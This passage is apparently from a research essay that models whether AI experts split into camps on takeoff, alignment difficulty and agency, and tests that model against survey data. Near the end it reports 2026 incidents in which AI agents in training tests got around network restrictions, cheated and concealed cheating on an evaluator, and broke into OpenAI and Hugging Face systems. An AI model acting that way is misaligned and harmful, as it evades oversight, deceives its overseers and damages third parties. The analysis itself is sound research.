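An AI system that can choose research questions, run experiments and act on the results doesn't have to wait for people. If it builds a successor this way, the successor can do the same work faster. Sarma and colleagues describe how this loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, shows that this possibility is no longer a fringe concern.

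However, the loop doesn't need an agent. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a broad collection of AI services that together automate research, without any single system that pursues long-term goals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts its takeoff with a model that automates machine learning engineering, a task that a tool could do. If specialised services prove more competent than a single integrated system, the fastest route might be the one with the least agency.

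Agents also might not lead to a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that hardware, data and diminishing returns will limit progress whether humans or AI do the research. On this view, superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

This is probably the weakest of the three links. It depends on AI systems being better researchers when they have their own goals, but most arguments for a fast takeoff require only that AI does the research.

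One weak link does not prevent a split, but one negative link can. Suppose the other two links each have a consistency pressure of 0.7 and the evidence is balanced. The shares of experts are then:

| Pressure between agency and takeoff | No to all | One yes | Two yes | Yes to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42% | 8% | 8% | 42% |
| 0 | 32% | 18% | 18% | 32% |
| −0.7 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |

The two peaks disappear when the pressure on this link falls below about −0.32, which is less than half the strength of the other two. The same figures apply if we vary either of the other links instead.

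Experts may also disagree about whether a link between two beliefs is positive or negative. If half of them think agency speeds up takeoff and half think it slows it down, a network estimated from everyone's answers would show no link, although every expert thinks the two are linked. Researchers can avoid this by asking each expert how likely a fast takeoff would be if AI systems had goals of their own, and how likely if they didn't.

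### Experts with mixed views

An expert who rejects one of the links can hold a mixed view without feeling inconsistent, and several well-known authors seem to do so. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, yet his essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes humans gradually losing control to AI. This combines slow takeoff with failed alignment, though describing such a failure doesn't mean he thinks it likely. Drexler describes rapid automation of research without agents. LeCun expects gradual progress and manageable risks, but his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes machines that plan towards objectives, so he may not belong in the camp that rejects every claim.

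Sarma and colleagues say that individual experts often hold hybrid views. One of their examples is a researcher who expects advanced AI soon but is unsure how quickly it will spread through the economy. They don't say how many experts hold such views, and their examples concern a different set of beliefs. Famous authors are not a representative sample, because someone with an unusual combination of views has more reason to write about it.

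### Adding evidence

For these nodes, outside influence is anything that bears directly on one proposition. For takeoff, an example is the share of AI research that AI systems do. Experts can interpret this figure differently. Sarma and colleagues note that a rising share might signal an approaching takeoff or only be what laboratories need to maintain their present pace.

Suppose the evidence favours a yes on each proposition by βτ = 0.3, which would lead 65% of experts to accept it if their beliefs were not linked. This direction is chosen for illustration. If the three links are equally strong, the probability formula gives these shares:

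| Consistency pressure | No to all | One yes | Two yes | Yes to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 24% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.27 | 8% | 15% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 4% | 8% | 76% |

The links enlarge both camps, including the one the evidence counts against. The group that says no to everything grows from 4% to 13%, although the evidence has not changed. The ratio of the larger camp to the smaller one is exp(6βτ), which is about six at every pressure, so the smaller camp can never exceed about 14%.

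Evidence also makes the second peak harder to reach. More experts say no to everything than say yes to exactly one proposition only when

4K > ln 3 + 2βτ

This gives a threshold of about 0.42, compared with 0.27 when the evidence is balanced.

Only the links vary in this table. Attention strengthens the evidence as well as the links, so the results differ if engaged experts have the same links as others but attend to them more. The row for normal attention in the next table repeats the last row of this one.

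| Attention | No to all | One yes | Two yes | Yes to all | Correlation between two beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16% | 27% | 32% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Half | 17% | 17% | 23% | 42% | 0.42 |
| Normal | 13% | 4% | 8% | 76% | 0.73 |
| Double | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 97% | 0.95 |

At a quarter of normal attention, the distribution of experts has one peak, at two yes answers. It has two peaks at normal attention. At twice the normal level, the second peak remains but contains only 3% of experts.

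### What the model predicts

To test the model, researchers need to know how engaged each expert is. Field asked people how familiar they were with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Familiarity is easy to measure, but anyone who knows that term has probably read authors who expect AI to become agentic, so the measure mixes engagement with exposure to one side's arguments. A better question would be how often an expert thinks about what her view of takeoff implies for alignment.

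**The model predicts two peaks among engaged experts and one among the rest.** To test this, researchers would count each expert's yes answers and compare the two groups' distributions. A single peak among the mixed views in a large group of engaged experts would count against the model. A single peak at one end would not, because lopsided evidence can produce it, so researchers should decide beforehand how to measure the evidence. A survey would need about 180 engaged experts to detect the dip between the small camp and the mixed views at normal attention.

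**Correlations should rise with engagement.** In the table, the correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.73 as attention quadruples. It still rises with shared evidence, as long as the evidence on each proposition is weaker than a single link. Equally low correlations among engaged and unengaged experts would count against the model, but the predicted rise would support it only slightly, because engaged experts may just know the standard arguments better or answer more carefully.

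**The model predicts that few engaged experts hold mixed views.** With the evidence above, the share of mixed views falls from about 69% without links to about 12% at a pressure of 0.7. It would count against the model if many engaged experts accepted all three links and still held mixed views. Drexler would not be a counterexample if he rejects the link between agency and takeoff, so a survey should ask about the links as well as the beliefs.

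**Experts may move little under moderate evidence, then shift on several beliefs together.** Suppose the evidence is balanced at first and the pressure is 0.7. A new finding then favours a fast takeoff by βτ = 0.3 but has no direct bearing on the other two propositions. Once experts have had time to respond, the share who expect a fast takeoff rises from 50% to 65%, and the shares who expect agency and hard alignment rise from 50% to 62%. On balance, roughly one expert in eight changes sides. With only three beliefs, some experts would switch soon after hearing the finding. If each proposition rests on many supporting beliefs, hysteresis could delay the switch until much more evidence has accumulated.

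Researchers could check this by surveying the same experts before and after a major finding about automated research. Small changes in belief by nearly all of them would count against the model. So would a change only in beliefs about takeoff among experts who say that takeoff bears on alignment difficulty and agency.

### If experts report coherent credences

These predictions assume that experts commit to one answer on each proposition. Suppose instead that every expert starts with a credence of 50% in each, considers the propositions linked to the same degree, and follows the rules of probability. The new finding about takeoff would raise each expert's credence in a fast takeoff to 65%, and her credences in agency and hard alignment to 62%. These averages match the earlier predictions, but everyone's credences have shifted a little and nobody has changed camps. Survey averages alone could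 not distinguish the two cases.

Two of the predictions fail for such experts. These experts don't resist moderate evidence and then change their views suddenly, because coherent updating has no hysteresis. Stronger links also don't reduce the number of mixed profiles, because an expert with credences of 60%, 45% and 55% has a profile only if a researcher converts her answers into yes or no.

Coherent reasoning can produce two peaks in experts' credences when the experts start far apart, because it can widen the gap between them, but not when they start from similar credences. Two peaks would therefore not be enough to confirm the attitude model. Correlated beliefs and joint shifts fit both the attitude model and coherent reasoning, so they can't help to choose between them.

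Asking experts about the links could help estimate how strong they are. Suppose an expert who has settled her view of agency gives hard alignment a 70% chance if takeoff is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. In the model, this corresponds to a link pressure of about 0.31. If all three links were that strong and experts committed to one answer on each question, the population would be just past the threshold for two camps, with 27% at each end and 23% at each of the two middle totals. If experts held coherent credences instead, the same links would not produce camps by themselves.

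Her answers would show which description fits her better. If she is 80% confident in a fast takeoff, she should be 64% confident that alignment is hard. If she says 90% instead, her beliefs agree with each other more than her reasoning supports. Random error would push some experts above the coherent figure and others below it, but consistency pressure should push them towards the nearer extreme. This effect should be stronger in experts who think about these questions most.

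## How the predictions compare with surveys of AI experts

A complete test of the model would require asking the same experts about takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency, measuring how much each of them thinks about how the three fit together, and publishing how many people chose each answer. Each of the main surveys does only part of this. A small one covers agency well, while in the largest ones different people answered different questions. Several report averages that could come from either one camp or two.

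### Tools and agents

Field's survey comes closest to measuring an attitude network. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who thought future AI would be a tool also tended to think that we can always turn AI off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In a second group of correlated answers, people who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation tended to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

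Field concludes that experts cluster into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". But the analysis grouped statements rather than people. Its diagram links two statements if the answers to them correlate at 0.25 or more, and such correlations can easily arise when the distribution of opinion has a single peak.

The standard deviations, which run from 1.03 to 1.32, don't show how the answers were distributed either. The standard deviation would be 1.0 if half the experts had answered 2 and half had answered 4, and 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers.

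Field also gives the share of people who agreed with each statement, which narrows down how the answers could have been distributed but does not fully determine it. The table shows two invented sets of answers to the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. Both match the published mean (3.06), standard deviation (1.07) and share who agreed (37%).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
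|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 7% | 25% | 31% | 29% | 8% |
| Two peaks | 1% | 40% | 22% | 26% | 11% |

The neutral share could be between about 20% and 46% for this statement, and between about 9% and 38% for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

The answers about turning AI off are more informative. No distribution with a single peak has the published mean of 2.76, standard deviation of 1.32 and 35% agreement, so there must be at least a small dip between two peaks, but it could be very small. For example, shares of 24%, 20%, 21%, 26% and 9%, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, would fit almost exactly, and their four-point dip is well within sampling error for about 100 people.

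The safety researchers in the sample may explain the dip. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study, and they averaged 1.29 on this statement, so nearly all strongly disagreed. Their published averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only about seven of them. Without them, the share who strongly disagreed would fall from 24% to about 19%, and the dip would almost disappear.

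Including these few people also raises the correlations, as pooling two districts did in the vaccine example. They scored far below average both on turning AI off and on the risks being overstated. This alone would produce a correlation of about 0.12 between the two statements, nearly half the correlation needed for a line in Field's diagram. The rest must come from something else, which could be mutual influence between the beliefs or a common cause.

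#### Familiarity and direction

Field did not measure how engaged the experts were, but did ask how well they knew certain safety concepts. One was *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well and that 37% knew at least a little about it.)

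Familiarity with these concepts is therefore associated with one side of the debate. The model can explain this if the evidence favours concern. But people who know the concepts have probably also read more of one side's arguments, or may have read about safety because they were already worried. Researchers could test the model better by using the individual answers in Field's survey to check whether people who know the concepts give fewer neutral answers and fewer mixed sets of answers.

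Field also had participants read one of four short texts and rate the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, which Field interprets as a sign of robust and coherent worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups this small, the experiment could easily miss an effect of half a point on the five-point scale.

### How estimates of catastrophe are spread

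AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the rounds of 2022 and 2023, the second of which had 2,778 participants. One question in 2023 asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Unusually, the paper gives the share for every answer:

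| Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 23% | 16% |

This distribution has one wide peak. That is good evidence that AI researchers as a whole had not split into two camps over the pace of AI, a subject on which people clearly take sides. It can't show whether the most engaged researchers had split.

The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, 34% now preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. The two sides were evenly balanced, with no sign of an empty middle.

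The survey also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of this question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This rise may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few of them can move the median a long way. Across the three versions of the question, the share of answers that put the probability at 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

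The 2024 answers give a rough picture of the distribution:

| Probability given | Below 10% | 10% to just under 25% | 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers | 49% | 25% | 26% |

The first band is the narrowest and contains the most people, so the main peak is at the low end. Because the average answer was 18.2%, no more than about 14% of researchers could have answered 90% or higher, even if everyone else had given the lowest answer their band allows. If the first band averaged 3% and the second 13%, the most worried quarter would average about 52%. The answers look like a single peak with a long tail of worried people rather than two camps near 0% and 100%, although there could still be a smaller peak within the tail.

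The number of peaks also depends on the scale. In terms of odds, 10% is as far from 0.1% as it is from 92%. A chart with equal bands of ten percentage points would put 0.1% and 10% close together and 92% far away. Two groups centred on 0.1% and 10% would merge into one peak on that chart but appear separate on a scale of log odds. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they look for peaks.

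#### Hope and fear in the same person

The 2023 survey also asked each participant to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The published totals imply that about 79% of the other participants did so. Optimists and pessimists therefore differ but overlap a great deal. AI Impacts likewise remarks that there are few confident optimists or confident pessimists.

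These answers fit people who are coherent but uncertain better than people who have committed to one scenario. They are not conclusive, because showing five outcomes and asking for a total of 100% encourages people to give each one some probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question for a similar reason. If the wording raises everyone's answer, it affects the averages more than the number of peaks in the distribution.

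*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The survey asked for a general attitude rather than a probability, so it is closer to what the models describe. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The middle answer is more than three times as common as the pessimistic one, so these totals don't show two camps.

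The people most likely to have split into two camps may be missing from these samples. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits. In public, some of these researchers seem uncertain. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts, so the interviews show only that some very engaged and worried researchers hold intermediate credences.

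### Takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked about all three subjects of the expert network, though not in the wording proposed in the previous section.

| Belief | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years? | Median answer: "even chance" (41–60%) |
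| Takeoff | Will AI be vastly better than people at every profession two years after it first outperforms them at every task? | Median: 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | How hard is it to build AI that does what people want and not just what they ask for, compared with other problems in AI? | 36% "harder", 21% "much harder" |
| Agency | Will at least some leading AI systems in 2043 take actions to attain power? | Median below "even chance" |

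The typical participant was undecided about the argument for a rapid feedback loop but thought vast superiority within two years was unlikely. The two questions describe different events over different periods, so these answers need not conflict, but they show that an expert could be in either camp on takeoff depending on the wording. The median estimate for superiority after thirty years was 60%.

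The agency question was one of eleven about traits that AI systems might have in 2043. Grace and colleagues report that answers varied widely for each trait. No more than 55% of participants chose "very likely" or "very unlikely", so at least 45% chose one of the three less extreme categories. A population split into two firmly committed camps would probably have far fewer people in those categories.

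Testing the model's other predictions requires knowing how the same person answered all these questions, which is difficult because many questions in the survey went to random subsets of participants. About 660 of the 2,778 participants answered the questions about 2043. If another set of questions had gone to an independent group of the same size, about 160 people would have answered both sets, and only about 37 would have answered three such sets. The test proposed earlier requires about 180 highly engaged experts. In some parts of the survey, each person received only one of several topics, so certain pairs of questions may have no respondents in common. AI Impacts has published code for reanalysing the 2023 responses, which would make the overlap easier to check.

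The published totals provide one indirect clue about consistency pressure. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do so for every occupation only by 2116. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Occupations largely consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. But if researchers regularly compared their views on the two subjects, the combined forecasts would probably be closer. The arguments that link takeoff, alignment difficulty and agency are much looser than the link between tasks and occupations, so the pressure to keep those beliefs consistent may be weak in researchers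 who seldom think about them together.

The survey could also roughly measure how much people's answers vary by chance, because each respondent answered two differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains.

### Groups that already disagreed

Some studies do show experts on two sides because the organisers chose participants from each side. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were mostly *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, while the concerned participants were specialists. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

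The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed. A chart of their views would therefore show two peaks, but it would not show how opinion is distributed among experts in general. Choosing people from both ends of a single broad peak would produce the same chart.

The lack of movement is more relevant, since the models predict that committed people will resist arguments. It could also be rational. The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring them closer together, and they expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. If neither side thought the other had decisive evidence, people with coherent beliefs would also have moved little.

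The two groups nearly agreed on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median probability was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants. This is hard to explain if each group has a general attitude for or against AI that influences every belief, and it fits better with a disagreement about what will happen this century.

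Differences between professions can also look like a split into camps. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting study in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. A survey that combined these groups could show several peaks on a logarithmic scale even if opinion within each profession had only one peak.

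Delphi studies can hide a split in opinion. Experts answer in several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Seeing other people's answers tends to pull a group together, so the final round can't show how divided the experts were at the start. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which the 272 participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

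One survey does report a split with little in between, though on a different subject. CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) asked experts how widely the ability to develop the most advanced AI would have spread by 2035. 46% expected only a few actors to have it, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to, and few experts landed in between. The two figures add up to 100%, so they don't show how few experts were in the middle. CFR suggests that the camps disagree about one underlying question, whether ever larger models and more computing power will keep improving AI. If so, a single disagreement could split opinion on several related forecasts without any pressure for consistency among them.

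### Credences for each premise

Estimates of overall risk combine many beliefs, so separate estimates for each step of the argument are more useful. In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents | 65% |
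| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This leads to humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these figures is about 5%. If we converted each figure to yes or no, Carlsmith would have a mixed profile, with a yes on building agents and a no on alignment being much harder. But his figures show that he is uncertain about most of the steps. We can't tell from them how strongly he links agency and alignment difficulty, because his premise about alignment already assumes agents.

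Several reviewers, and later a group of superforecasters, gave their own probabilities for the same premises. These estimates can be checked for mixed profiles in the same way. But the reviewers were chosen for their expertise or interest, so their answers can't establish how common each profile is among experts.

Multiplication can also make moderate disagreements look like opposite camps. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned expert each consider all six premises equally likely. To reach the overall figures of 0.12% and 20% from the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptic must give each premise about 33% and the concerned expert about 76%. Neither is close to certain about any single premise, yet one overall estimate is more than 160 times the other. If a survey asked only for the overall risk, readers could easily mistake these two people for members of irreconcilable camps.

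### After the incidents of summer 2026

The model also predicts that strong evidence on one belief will change the others. Events in 2026 provided a possible test. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

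SmartMania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and outwit it. This is evidence about agency, but experts can interpret it differently. Those who expect AI to become agentic may see systems pursuing their own goals, while those who regard AI as a tool may see software doing what a badly designed test rewarded.

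If the incidents were as strong evidence for agency as the previous section's hypothetical finding was for a fast takeoff, the share of experts who expect a fast takeoff should rise from 50% to about 62% at a consistency pressure of 0.7, but only to 55% at 0.27. With no links, it should stay at 50%. Takeoff is a better test than alignment difficulty because agents that evade controls are also direct evidence that alignment is hard. Takeoff is still an imperfect test, since the incidents may have convinced some experts that AI is more capable than they had thought.

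Later surveys do not answer the question. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said that AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. Asked whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% found it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. These answers have no obvious gap in the middle. But the reports give only separate totals for each question, so we can't tell whether the same people gave the worrying answer each time.

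The results differ from those of earlier surveys more on the pace of development than on risk. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In December 2024, 51% of those in the AI Impacts survey gave at least that chance of extinction or a similar loss of power. Nearly 40% in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most powerful systems and another 16% wanted a temporary halt, whereas only 34% in the AI Impacts survey had preferred slower progress.

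The two surveys differed in wording and recruitment, which could account for both results. Had they been the same in both respects, the results would suggest that opinion on pace had changed without a matching change in estimates of risk. Some researchers may also have copied their view of the right pace from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who both said in September that the industry should slow down. Those researchers could have changed that view without reconsidering anything else.

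Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others considered it low, and a third group said that too little is known to give an estimate. A chart of the numerical answers would leave out the third group, whose members may be the ones with no firm view, and so could make opinion look more divided.

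The largest recent samples come from different populations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. This question is close to one about agency, but the respondents were not AI researchers, and without an earlier survey of the same people, we can't tell whether the incidents affected their answers.

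Samples of about 100 would be too small in any case. Two separate surveys would each need nearly 300 experts to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 62% in the share who expect a fast takeoff, and over 1,600 to detect a rise to 55%. Surveying the same experts each time would require fewer people, because stable differences between individuals cancel out.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Those answers predate the public disclosure of the incidents. Asking the same people again could show how much their view of the overall risk had changed, but not which beliefs had changed. Repeating older questions on agency would help identify those beliefs. Field's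 statement about tools without goals and the AI Impacts question about AI systems seeking power were both answered before the summer of 2026, and the original respondents could answer them again alongside a question on takeoff.
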